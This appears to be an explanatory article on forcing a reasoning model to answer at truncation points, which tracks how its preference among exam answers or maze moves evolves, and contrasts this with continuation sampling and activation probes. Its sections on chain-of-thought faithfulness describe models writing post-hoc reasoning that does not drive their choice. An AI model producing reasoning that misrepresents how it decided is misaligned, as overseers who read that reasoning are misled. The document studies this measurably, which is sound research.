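# Tracking a language model's preference between actions as it reasons

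## What is measured, and where the method came from

Reasoning models are language models that write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Researchers can cut the reasoning off at any point and make the model choose immediately. Repeating this after each sentence gives the probability of each option at that point, which shows how the choice developed. Most studies apply the technique to exam-style questions, and a few recent ones apply it to actions.

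In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an action is one move in a maze. The model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, steers an agent through a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text characters, with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. At each step, it receives the current grid, writes its reasoning, and outputs one move (LEFT, RIGHT, UP or DOWN). The reasoning is long for such a small choice, with a median of 1,480 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and a maximum of 9,733.

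If a model's final move is UP, that alone doesn't show whether UP was already the most likely move before the reasoning began, became the most likely halfway through, or did so only in the last few sentences. Reading the reasoning doesn't settle this either, because a model can keep writing about doors and walls long after the probability of each move has stopped changing.

### Tokens, probabilities and activations

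Given a sequence of tokens, a language model computes one number for every token in its vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, and a higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities:

$$p(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum is over all the tokens being compared. To generate text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. The reasoning trace is the text generated between the prompt and the final action or answer.

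Researchers usually measure a choice by applying softmax to the logits of the candidate options alone. If the four moves had logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0, for example, their probabilities would be about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. Adding 5 to all four logits would leave these probabilities the same, because they depend only on the differences between the logits. The probabilities therefore don't show how likely the model was to write some other word. They would sum to one even if the four moves together held only a hundredth of the total probability.

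Each layer of the model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In gpt-oss-20b, each list contains 2,880 numbers. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses such a list to predict something, for instance which action the model will emit.

Two studies have used probes to find when a model chooses an action, with very different results. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model would call an external tool. Their probes predicted the decision before the first reasoning token, with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four pairings of model and benchmark. (AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random "call" case above a random "no call" case, so guessing gives 0.5.) *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that reasons about whether to intervene or abstain. For most of the reasoning, activations predicted the decision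 hardly better than the text did, and the probe's score rose sharply only at the end, to 0.976. With reasoning switched off, a probe at the same position in the prompt reached 0.997 before the model had written anything. The timing therefore has to be measured case by case, even for a yes-or-no action.

### Why a model can continue from any text

A language model computes next-token probabilities from its trained weights and the preceding tokens, with no separate record of which tokens it generated and which a person typed. An experimenter can therefore cut a finished reasoning trace short, add a few words, and run the model on the result as if it had produced the whole text.

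A prefix is the part of the trace before the cut, and the empty prefix contains no reasoning. The answer-forcing suffix is fixed text added after the prefix so that the next token has to be a choice. In *STEP* (2026), the suffix is "Final Answer:". In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), it is a marker that ends the reasoning section, followed by the opening of an answer field, and the researchers then collect the logits of the four answer letters. Both experiments score answers to multiple-choice questions. Okcu and colleagues use the same method to score the four moves in the maze.

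The resulting distribution over the candidates describes the choice the model would make if it were forced to stop reasoning at that point, although in the original run it kept reasoning. This difference between the measured situation and the real one has been part of the method from the start.

### Early answering in 2023

The procedure predates current reasoning models. Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced it as "early answering" in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). At that time, models wrote out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, mostly because they were prompted to think step by step. The researchers, nearly all at Anthropic, wanted to know whether this text is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents the process behind the model's answer. It can fail to be faithful if the model writes it after the conclusion is already certain, which the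 researchers called post-hoc reasoning.

The researchers gave eight multiple-choice tasks to a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned as a helpful assistant. For each question, they collected 100 samples of reasoning and split each sample into sentences. They then truncated each sample after zero sentences, one, two, and so on, and each time asked the model for the single most likely answer. They reported the match rate, which is how often the truncated reasoning led to the same answer as the complete reasoning. If the answer stops changing early, the later sentences did not affect it.

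Tasks were compared by the area over the match-rate curve. A large area means that cutting the reasoning off early often changed the answer, so less of the reasoning was post-hoc.

| Task | Subject | Area over the curve | Accuracy change with reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 0.44 | +15.32 |
| LogiQA | Logic questions from a civil-service exam | 0.26 | +1.02 |
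| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | +3.77 |
| HellaSwag | Text completion | 0.12 | −4.69 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.11 | +4.38 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.07 | +2.71 |
| ARC (Challenge) | Harder school science | 0.05 | +2.28 |
| ARC (Easy) | School science | 0.02 | +0.77 |

On the three science tasks at the bottom of the table, the reasoning changed the answer in fewer than 10% of cases. On AQuA it changed the answer in more than 60%, and the match rate stayed low until the last two sentences. The right-hand column shows that reasoning can influence answers without improving them. Reasoning barely improved accuracy on LogiQA, even though answers depended on it more there than on any other task except AQuA. On HellaSwag, reasoning influenced the answers but made them worse.

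The same group ran a companion test in which another model planted a mistake in one sentence and the first model continued from there. This test ranked the tasks in almost the same order. The group also compared models of different sizes by checking how often each model's answer with no reasoning differed from its answer with all of it. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. They attribute this to a model needing the reasoning less when it can already answer confidently. This explanation was supported by results on addition problems, where answers changed less often for larger models and for easier sums.

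Lanham and colleagues interpreted high match rates cautiously. They wrote that reasoning that changes the answer may still be unfaithful in some other way, and that post-hoc reasoning may be faithful. A model might, for example, reach a result internally by the same steps that it later writes out. They also had no independent view of the model's internal process, so they could not check their tests against it. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* that others have since questioned whether changing the reasoning and observing the answer is a valid test of faithfulness.

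The numbers in the table describe one model from 2023 whose reasoning averaged four sentences. They are no guide to models that train on reasoning and produce thousands of tokens of it, but the method of cutting the reasoning short is still used.

### From one answer per cut to a distribution

Lanham and colleagues obtained the probabilities of all the answer options but reported only whether the answers matched. Later work reported the probabilities, first for the final answer alone and then for every option at every cut. Lewis-Lim and colleagues, following a 2025 method called Chain-of-Probe, plotted the softmax probability of the model's final answer after each reasoning step. In QwQ-32B, this probability shifted noticeably during the reasoning even on questions where the answer never changed, which a match rate would not show.

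A flat curve is also ambiguous. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues planted a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion, reasoning models that followed it tended to show a high and steady probability for the hinted answer from the beginning, even when the text openly named the hint as the reason for the answer. In those cases, the written reasoning had little influence on the choice but accurately identified its source, which supports the 2023 caveat.

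Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, make the case for keeping the whole distribution. In one of their traces the answer 12 leads at first and then loses ground to 18. The final answer can't reveal that change, and neither can entropy, a single number for how evenly the probability is spread. A split of 0.9 to 0.1 has the same entropy as a split of 0.1 to 0.9, though the leading option is different. (They estimate their distributions by letting the model finish its reasoning many times from each cut, which is a different measurement from an immediate choice.)

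### When the options are actions

The results since 2023 in the last few paragraphs all concern answers to questions. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, applied Lanham and colleagues' cut to both answers and actions. In the action task, one of four, the model had to select one tool from a fixed list. Qwen3-4B selected the same tool at every cut in 97.7% of cases. It gave the same answer at every cut for 58.6% of multiple-choice questions and 19.4% of questions with a numeric answer.

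Actions do not always settle early. In the maze, the leading move changed several times in an average decision. Tool choices may settle early simply because the choice is easy when one tool on the list plainly fits the request. Actions still differ from answers in ways that affect how a preference is measured and what the measurement means.

The environment fixes the options. In the maze they are LEFT, RIGHT, UP and DOWN, and each is a different move, so no answers need to be merged. Datta and colleagues did have to merge answers, because their model wrote free-form search queries, and two differently worded queries could amount to the same search. They compared the queries numerically and counted two as one if their similarity was above a set threshold.

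Several actions may also be equally good. An exam question normally has one correct option, but an agent in open space can often reach the key by two routes of the same length. Okcu and colleagues therefore use a planner that computes the shortest paths and returns a set of one or more optimal moves. If the model gives UP and RIGHT a probability of 0.5 each, it may be split between a good move and a bad one or between two equally good ones, and the probabilities alone don't distinguish these cases. Likewise, if the most probable move changes from UP to RIGHT, the new move may be just as good.

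An agent has to choose again after every move, whereas a question is answered once. Okcu and colleagues tracked preferences through 95 runs of the maze containing 1,276 decisions, or roughly 13 per run. At each step the model saw the current grid and whether it held the key, but none of its earlier moves, so every decision began again from the empty prefix. An agent that returns to the same cell with the key and door unchanged gets exactly the same prompt as before, so if it moves differently, the difference comes from randomness in generating the reasoning. Many practical agents keep a history, which would make their consecutive choices harder to separate. Even in the maze, decisions within a run aren't independent, because each move determines the next position, so the researchers computed their error margins by resampling whole runs instead of single decisions.

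### What "preference", "belief" and "commitment" mean

This research uses words borrowed from talk about people, and it is easy to read too much into them. The preferred action is the one with the highest probability in a forced reading. The eventual action is the one the model emits after it finishes reasoning. Commitment means that a series of readings has met a stated rule for stability, so the commitment point depends on the rule. Okcu and colleagues state that they use such terms as operational descriptions of measured behaviour and internal representations, and that the terms aren't evidence of subjective experience or intention.

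Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, state a similar limit for answers. They measure the probability that a model assigns to a specified set of answers in specified wordings, and they deny that this measures "unrestricted semantic belief". Rewording the same options can change the probability.

In the maze, "belief" also means information about the surroundings: where the agent stands, whether it holds the key, and whether the next cell is a wall. Okcu and colleagues measured it by training probes on activations and by asking the model directly. They compared the two methods at 15 grid positions on whether the cell to the left was blocked. The model's direct answers were always right, and the probes were right in 73.3% of cases. The direct questions required a separate run of the model, so the answers may have included information the model didn't use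 when it chose the original move.

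## How a single reading is taken

A forced reading turns one prefix into one probability distribution over the candidate actions. The steps are the same for exam answers and for moves in a maze:

1. Give the model the prompt and let it write its complete reasoning trace and its final choice.
2. Choose the points at which to cut the trace, including the empty prefix.
3. For one cut, join the prompt, the prefix and the answer-forcing suffix into a single text.
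4. Run the model on this text and record the next-token logit of each candidate.
5. Apply softmax to these logits to get the reading.
6. Go back to step 3 for the next cut.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, write the text from step 3 as a formula. For a trace of $n$ sentences cut after sentence $i$, it is

$$X_i = P + B + C_i + E + S$$

Here $P$ is the prompt, $B$ is the marker that opens the reasoning, $C_i$ is the first $i$ sentences of the reasoning, and $E$ is the marker that closes it. $S$ is a phrase that leads straight into an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is". Together, $E$ and $S$ form the answer-forcing suffix. $X_0$ contains no reasoning and $X_n$ contains all of it.

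The model also has to process the suffix, so the reading describes a moment slightly after the cut. According to *Reasoning Theater*, the few forward passes before the answer let the model gather information from the earlier text. (A forward pass is one run of the network.)

### The procedure in the maze

Okcu and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at temperature 0.7. Temperature divides every logit before softmax, so a value below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely. All runs used the same grid, with 39 walkable cells. The agent collects the key by entering its cell and can then pass the door. A move into a wall or the locked door leaves the agent in place.

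The reasoning across all 95 runs came to about 2.37 million tokens. The researchers took at most 80 prefixes per decision, usually cutting the trace every 20 tokens and less often in long traces. In the longest trace, the cuts were about 120 tokens apart. In total, they took 98,310 prefixes, an average of 77 per decision. A quarter of the traces had fewer than 642 tokens, so to reach that average, the cuts in short traces must have been less than 20 tokens apart. This method misses a preference that changes and changes back between two cuts.

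At each prefix they appended the same suffix, collected the logits of LEFT, RIGHT, UP and DOWN, and applied softmax. They don't mention a temperature for this step, but they divided the logits by 0.7 when they scored the model's answers to questions about the grid. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0, dividing by 0.7 would raise the first probability from 0.61 to 0.74. The order of the options stays the same, but confidence values from the two procedures aren't directly comparable.

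At the last cut, the preferred action matched the eventual action in all 1,276 decisions, so the suffix didn't change the choice once the reasoning was almost complete. This can't confirm the earlier readings, because the model never actually chose an action at those points.

Other researchers place their cuts differently. Scalena and colleagues cut after every sentence. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, cut at intervals of 10% of the trace's length in tokens, which makes traces of different lengths easy to average. However, the cuts can be far apart, with more than 760 tokens between them in one trace of 7,639 tokens. They can also fall anywhere in the text, and one splits the number 5.5.

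### Logits, one written answer or many samples

Reading the logits gives the probability of every candidate in a single pass, but the experimenter has to know the candidates in advance, and each one has to start with a different token.

When the answer is free-form, such as the result of a calculation, researchers can let the model write it out. Scalena and colleagues do this with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and use a program to check whether two answers are equivalent. They acknowledge that a sentence could move a lot of probability from one answer to another without changing which one is most probable, and that their written answers would not show this shift.

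A third option is to sample several answers after the same forced stop and count them. This works without access to logits, but it is imprecise. If an action has a true probability of 0.5, ten samples estimate it with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 10}$, or about 0.16. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes 100 samples. (Continuation sampling, in which the model finishes its reasoning each time, measures something else.)

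Greedy and sampled answers can also disagree. Okcu and colleagues compared them on questions about the grid, not on moves. When asked whether the key was in a neighbouring cell, the model was right in 67.4% of 132 cases with greedy decoding and in 97.0% when they took the most common of ten sampled answers. On questions about walls, the goal and the door, the two methods differed by at most about three percentage points. Temperature can't change which single token is most probable, so the gap on the key suggests that the model wrote something else before its answer, or that the two runs differed in another way.

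Scoring by logits is older than reasoning models. According to *Look at the Text* (2024), researchers used it for models such as GPT-3 because these followed instructions too poorly to write interpretable answers. Later models, trained to follow instructions, write usable answers, but *My Answer is C* (2024) found that their first-token probabilities often didn't match what they wrote. A model that is about to write "My answer is C" gives little probability to any letter as its first word, so comparing the letters at that position reveals little. The answer-forcing suffix helps by supplying the opening words, so that the letter is expected next.

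### Actions longer than one token

The four moves begin with different letters, so their first tokens always differ. A tool call, with a function name and arguments, takes many tokens. The most direct way to score one is to add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log p(a) = \sum_{j=1}^{l} \log p(a_j \mid X, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

Here $X$ is the text from step 3 and $l$ is the number of tokens in action $a$. The formula gives the probability that the model writes exactly this string. It penalises long actions, because each token multiplies the probability by at most one. It also splits an action's probability among the different ways of writing it, for example when the arguments can come in either order.

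A common correction for length is to average over the tokens. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that multiplies the token probabilities of a trial answer and takes the $l$-th root, where $l$ is the number of tokens. The method uses this score to decide whether the model is confident enough to stop reasoning. The same correction can favour long actions when it is used to compare them with short ones. Suppose one call has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, and another has five, the first at 0.4 and the rest at 0.95. The full products are 0.40 and 0.33, so the short call leads. The corrected scores are 0.63 and 0.80, so the long call leads, but only because most of its tokens were easy to predict once it had begun.

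The experimenter can avoid both problems by listing the possible calls as A, B, C and so on, and scoring the letters. But the model then chooses from a list instead of writing its own call, and the list may include calls it would never have written. The letters also introduce biases, described below.

Reading only the first token of a long action takes little compute, but two options may share that token. Two functions called search_web and search_files could both begin with "search". A high probability for that token would show that the model is about to search, but not whether it will search the web or files. Scalena and colleagues had this problem with answers to questions, and discarded every trace in which an intermediate answer and the final one started with the same token. The collision rate averaged about 9% but varied widely between tasks, and they note that discarding these traces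 biases the sample towards answers that are easy to tell apart.

### Probability outside the candidates

Softmax over the candidates alone doesn't show how likely the model was to write something else. A useful check is to apply softmax to the whole vocabulary first and record the total probability outside the candidates.

Ballon and colleagues took such readings from five models on two sets of multiple-choice questions: GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions in 14 subject areas). With the complete trace, the share of probability outside the answer letters was at most 0.2% for the two gpt-oss models but about 25% for Qwen3-8B. In 27% of its traces, Qwen3-8B used a LaTeX command that draws a box around an answer. On GPQA Diamond, "A" was the most probable letter in 82.2% of traces with the box and 16.5% of those without it. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy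 was 33.6% with the box and 71.6% without it. Normalising over the letters would have hidden the large share of probability outside them and left an apparent preference for "A".

Okcu and colleagues normalise over the four moves and do not report how much probability fell outside them. This probability was reassuringly low for gpt-oss-20b on exam questions, but those measurements used a different prompt and different candidates.

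### Preferences before any reasoning

At the empty prefix, the model in the maze already favours some moves. The eventual action has a mean probability of 0.34 there, when an even split would give 0.25. The average conceals large differences:

| Eventual action | Mean probability at the empty prefix |
|---|---|
| RIGHT | 0.66 |
| LEFT | 0.37 |
| UP | 0.14 |
| DOWN | 0.14 |

When the model ends up choosing RIGHT, that move therefore starts well ahead, but when it ends up choosing UP or DOWN, the chosen move starts with less than an even share of the probability. A high probability for RIGHT early in a trace may have nothing to do with the reasoning so far, so each later reading needs to be compared with the one taken at the empty prefix.

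The model may have this preference because it favours the word RIGHT, or because it has inferred from the drawing that the route tends to lead right. These explanations are hard to separate with only one layout. Mirroring the grid would help, since a preference for the word would stay with RIGHT while a preference based on the map would move to LEFT.

Early preferences can also be informed. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model answered forecasting questions with and without reasoning. On 67% of the test questions, its answer without reasoning matched its most common answer after reasoning.

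A model can also favor some answer letters regardless of what they stand for. *Reasoning Beyond Bias* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) measured this in Llama 3.1 8B by replacing the question and all four options with placeholder words, so that only the letters differed, and averaging each letter's probability over every possible order. The average was highest for A, followed by D, B and C.

They then gave the model real exam questions. To avoid comparing letters directly, they asked about each option separately and compared the probabilities of the reply "Yes". The model's choices still correlated with the letters' baseline probabilities, with an $r^2$ of 0.68. After up to 100 tokens of reasoning, $r^2$ rose to 0.93 and the model chose C almost every time. The relationship was negative, with less probable letters chosen more often, which the researchers could not explain. Each correlation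 rests on only four letters, so a high $r^2$ could easily arise by chance. Even so, the lopsided choices suggest that reasoning, or a shared reply, may not remove label bias. Shuffling the order of the options and averaging the readings is safer.

### Reasoning that continues after the stop

A model may keep reasoning after the marker that ends its reasoning is inserted. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) inserted the marker partway through traces from four models, on four sets of maths problems and one of science questions, and counted how often the model later wrote a second end marker itself. Under one rule, they inserted the marker once the model gave a confident trial answer, and under the other, once several trial answers in a row agreed.

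| Model | Second marker, confidence rule | Second marker, agreement rule |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |

The text before the second marker looked like more reasoning and contained nearly all the uses of "Wait", a word these models often write when they reconsider. In R1-Distill-14B on one set of maths problems, a second marker never appeared when the model had ended its reasoning unprompted, but it appeared in about 40% of cases when the cut had removed at least nine-tenths of the reasoning. Readings from the earliest prefixes are therefore the most likely to be affected.

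Koh and colleagues suspected that the model's attention to the inserted marker was too weak. When they artificially increased it, the rate of second markers fell from 100% to 19.2% among 99 affected maths problems. Accuracy also fell, from 91.9% to 79.8%, apparently because the unplanned reasoning had been helping.

Even an empty reasoning section can fail to stop a model from reasoning. Tan and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter model a ready-made reasoning section in place of its own. On a set of 500 maths problems, it still wrote 3,550 tokens on average, compared with 3,462 when it reasoned normally. The smaller models in the same experiment wrote far less than usual, so the stop mostly worked for them.

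This matters most when the model can write out its answer, because what looks like an immediate answer may follow hundreds of tokens of further reasoning. Reading the logits at a single position prevents this, because the model generates no more tokens before the reading. The model may still give "Wait" a high probability at that position, which is another reason to record the probability of tokens other than the candidates. Koh and colleagues did not test gpt-oss-20b.

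### The wording of the suffix

The suffix pressures the model to answer. For Qwen3, Ballon and colleagues used a sentence about the user's limited time followed by the end marker, then repeated the experiment with the end marker alone. Accuracy, confidence and the frequency of changed answers followed the same patterns with both suffixes.

*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) studies how Qwen3 models interpret "some" and "or", for instance whether they take "some" to imply "not all". Full-length reasoning made that interpretation less common under two ways of stopping the reasoning, and also when a three-way choice replaced Yes and No. But the three-way version also changed the question from what the speaker believes to whether the implication follows from the sentence. Changing the labels to check for bias can therefore change what the experiment measures.

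These checks compare averages over many questions, so they support general trends more than any individual reading, which could still depend on the wording. Both checks also deal with answers rather than actions, so an experiment on actions needs its own test with a second suffix.

### Is it the content of the prefix that matters?

Inserting a thousand tokens could change a model's choice for reasons unrelated to their content. Ballon and colleagues tested this by replacing the prefix with three alternatives of exactly the same length. Random tokens test the effect of length. Reasoning about a different question tests the effect of form, since it reads like normal reasoning but has the wrong content. The original tokens, shuffled, test whether the words have an effect without their order.

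The results for gpt-oss-20b, the model from the maze, show how much the content matters when the inserted text is as long as the full trace:

| Inserted text | Accuracy, GPQA Diamond | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 42.5% |
| The model's own reasoning | 65.7% | 74.6% |
| Random tokens | 40.4% | 41.5% |
| Reasoning about another question | 34.9% | 24.1% |
| Its own reasoning, shuffled | 44.8% | 53.0% |

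Random tokens made almost no difference, so length alone can't explain the gain. Reasoning about another question did harm, especially on MMLU-Pro, perhaps because it steered the model towards the other question's answer. Shuffled reasoning kept about a third of the gain on MMLU-Pro, possibly because an answer letter or a key term can still have an effect without the sentences around it.

Across all five models and both benchmarks, the original reasoning raised accuracy by 18.1 to 33.1 points, while shuffled reasoning raised it by 0.3 to 10.8. These controls support the view that a forced reading changes in response to the text's content. They don't establish that the text describes how the model reached its choice, and Ballon and colleagues don't claim that it does.

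### Access and cost

The full procedure requires access to the raw reasoning trace, the ability to make the model continue from text the experimenter supplies, and the probabilities of the candidate tokens. Open-weight models such as gpt-oss and Qwen3 provide all three. The method cannot be used with a service that returns only a summary of the reasoning. If a service returns no token probabilities, the experimenter can use repeated sampling instead.

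Some services return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, so an unlikely candidate may be missing. Okcu and colleagues had this problem when they questioned a model about the grid through such a service. They normalised over the labels that appeared, and recorded which were missing and how much probability the list left out.

Each reading takes at least one forward pass, so a trace of $n$ sentences needs up to $n+1$. In the maze, the 98,310 readings add about 4% to the 2.37 million passes that generated the reasoning, if the software stores and reuses its intermediate results for each prefix. Otherwise, the model has to process every prefix from the beginning, roughly 90 million tokens in total. Sampling ten answers per cut multiplies the number of readings by ten, and letting the model write long answers adds a pass for every token.

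*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* found that a single reading, taken by forcing an answer without reasoning, used 50 to 70 times less compute than letting the model reason. Scalena and colleagues still consider a reading after every sentence too compute-intensive to be practical, and they trained activation probes to estimate the same information while the model generates its reasoning.

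## Choosing now compared with choosing after more reasoning

A forced reading gives the choice a model would make if it had to stop reasoning at the cut. To estimate what the model will probably choose if it continues, researchers let it finish its reasoning many times from the same prefix and count the final choices. This method is called continuation sampling.

The two results can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model in the maze is comparing two routes to the key. It has written that the route starting UP takes six moves, and it has counted four moves so far on the route starting RIGHT. A wall further on makes that second route eight moves long. In nearly every continuation, the model will finish the count and choose UP. But if the experimenter makes it choose now, it may guess RIGHT, because it has written down six moves for UP and only four so far for RIGHT.

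| Method | LEFT | RIGHT | UP | DOWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced reading | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Continuation sampling (16 runs) | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

Both rows are correct, but they measure different things. In the opposite case, a forced reading could give UP 0.95 while half of the continuations go on to mention a locked door and end in LEFT.

### The formula and the sampling error

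The probability that the model eventually chooses $a$, given the first $k$ tokens of its reasoning, is a sum over every way the reasoning could continue:

$$p_k(a) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid Q, c_{1:k}) \; P(a \mid Q, c_{1:k}, r)$$

Here $Q$ is the prompt, $c_{1:k}$ is the prefix and $r$ is one possible continuation of the reasoning. Each continuation counts in proportion to how likely the model is to write it. There are too many continuations to add up, so researchers sample some and use the share that end in $a$ as an estimate.

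Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues did this for answers to questions. They tested sixteen open-weight models with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters, most of which had no special training in long reasoning. The questions came from four benchmarks: two sets of school-level word problems (GSM8K and SVAMP), algebra problems from a competition set (MATH) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC). For each question, the model wrote one trace at temperature 0.7. They cut the trace every 16 tokens, starting with the empty prefix, and sampled 16 continuations from each cut with the same settings. They limited generation to 600 tokens, so their traces are much shorter than those in the maze.

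With 16 continuations, the standard error of an estimated probability $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/16}$, or 0.125 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.075 when $p$ is 0.9. The standard error of the difference between estimates at two neighbouring cuts can reach 0.18, so an apparent rise from 0.5 to 0.7 could easily be noise. An option with a true probability of 0.05 does not appear in 44% of samples of 16.

The noise also makes preferences appear to switch when they haven't. If two options have true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the less likely option leads in 14% of samples of 16 continuations, and the two tie in another 14%.

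### Why the average shift is unpredictable

The probabilities that continuation sampling estimates have a property that limits how they can move. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues don't state it, but it follows from their definition. Let $x$ be the next token, which the model will pick with probability $P(x \mid c_{1:k})$. Leaving out $Q$ for brevity, the average of the next distribution over all possible tokens is

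$$E[p_{k+1}(a) \mid c_{1:k}] = \sum_x P(x \mid c_{1:k}) \, P(a \mid c_{1:k}, x) = P(a \mid c_{1:k}) = p_k(a)$$

The expected next distribution therefore equals the present one, and repeating the argument extends this to any number of tokens. Such a sequence is called a martingale. If someone could predict that UP's probability would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 on average, 80% of continuations would already end in UP, so its present probability would be 0.8.

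Expected entropy can't rise either. Entropy is a concave function, which means that the average entropy of several distributions is never higher than the entropy of their average (Jensen's inequality). Combining this with the result above gives

$$E[H(p_{k+1}) \mid c_{1:k}] \le H(p_k)$$

On a single trace, entropy can still go up. Suppose UP has a probability of 0.8 and one other move has the remaining 0.2. With probability 0.75 the next sentence confirms the route and raises UP to 0.9, and with probability 0.25 it mentions a wall and lowers UP to 0.5. The average probability of UP is still 0.8. Entropy falls from 0.72 bits to 0.47 in the first case and rises to 1.00 in the second, with an average of 0.60.

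These results hold only if the trace and its continuations come from the same model with the same settings, including any limit on total length. The experimenter also can't select traces by how they ended or use later text to decide where to cut. For example, cutting every 16 tokens is fine, but cutting at the midpoint of the finished trace isn't, because the midpoint depends on the trace's final length.

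A graph of the probability of the eventual choice always shows the option that won, so it tends to rise even though no option's probability drifts predictably. This selection by outcome is easy to overlook. In the example with the wall, the expected probability of the eventual choice rises from 0.68 to 0.74 in one step.

### Why forced readings can drift

Forced readings obey no such rule. With an answer-forcing suffix $s$, the present reading is $P(a \mid c_{1:k}, s)$. The average reading one token later is

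$$\sum_x P(x \mid c_{1:k}) \, P(a \mid c_{1:k}, x, s)$$

These two quantities need not be equal. The present reading adds the suffix directly after the prefix, before the model can write $x$, while continuation sampling lets the model write $x$ and everything that follows.

An observer can therefore sometimes predict which way a forced reading will move. In the invented maze example, the probability of RIGHT will almost certainly fall once the model finishes counting. Average entropy can also rise, for instance when the model starts with a confident guess and then actually compares two routes.

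### Both measurements on the same traces

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, took both measurements from the same prefixes, again for answers. They used two Qwen3 models, with thinking mode on and off, and gpt-oss-120b. At each cut, they sampled eight continuations. They also appended "Therefore, the final answer is" and the opening of an answer box to the same prefix, and had the model complete the answer greedily. The table shows the share of correct answers after 10% of the trace, on 500 competition maths problems (MATH-500) and on GPQA Diamond.

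| Model | MATH-500, continued | MATH-500, forced | GPQA, continued | GPQA, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 75% | 34% | 73% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 76% | 29% | 65% | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 70% | 25% | 64% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 74% | 21% | 60% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 22% | 82% | 19% |

The size of the gap is uncertain. For Qwen3-32B with thinking on MATH-500, it is 41 points in this table and 54 in another table in the same paper. The estimate for each problem is also rough, because it comes from only eight continuations and has a standard error of up to 0.18. Wang and Zhu claim that eight samples fall within 0.25 of the true value at least 91% of the time, but the inequality they cite guarantees only 26%. Still, the gap is large for every model, and it shrinks as the prefix grows, to about 9 points at the halfway cut for Qwen3-32B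 with thinking.

In one problem, the model had to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100. All eight continuations from 10% of the way through the trace reached the correct answer of −50, but the forced answer at that point was 50. The forced answer kept the wrong sign until 80% of the way through. In another problem, the model had to apply $f(x) = 2^x$ four times, starting from 1, and take the square root of the result. All eight continuations gave 256, but the forced answer was 4, the value after two of the four applications.

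In a finer test on 50 of the maths problems, forced readings drifted predictably. Their accuracy rose from 32% to 91% as the cut moved from 2% to 50% of the trace, while the share of correct continuations stayed near 90%.

Wang and Zhu conclude that the model knows the answer before it can state it, but their own baseline weakens this claim. A majority vote over eight attempts by Qwen3-32B with no prefix was correct on 87.6% of the maths problems they compared, against 89.0% for continuations from the 10% cut. The model could solve most of these problems from scratch, so it may have worked out the answer after the cut. Replacing 30% of the prefix's tokens with random ones lowered success at the 10% cut by only 2.8 points. Wang and Zhu take this as evidence that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state, but the same result would appear if the model started the problem again.

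Forced readings can make an answer seem less determined than it is. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), stopping the model after its first reasoning step produced the correct answer in only 3.5% of the trials that eventually ended correctly. The paper concludes that the answer is not determined early. The result shows that the model can rarely answer correctly after one step, but not how likely it already was to reach the correct answer if it kept reasoning.

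The martingale property also provides a check on continuation data. For Qwen3-32B with thinking, the share of correct continuations on MATH-500 fell from 81.0% at the halfway cut to 67.5% at the 90% cut. The fall more likely comes from the setup than from the cause Wang and Zhu suggest, which is that later tokens disturb an answer the model could already reach. Under unchanged sampling, such disturbances can't lower the average between cuts, because continuations from the halfway cut already include them. Wang and Zhu placed their cuts at fractions of the finished trace, and they mention capping continuations at twice the remaining length, which leaves little room near the end.

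### Forcing an answer is an intervention

The experimenter writes the suffix, and it changes what the model does next. Datta and colleagues describe their method as an explicit intervention to halt the reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* calls the forcing prompt "off-policy", meaning the model would not have produced it itself, and suggests this may be one reason forced answers were less accurate than activation probes in smaller models.

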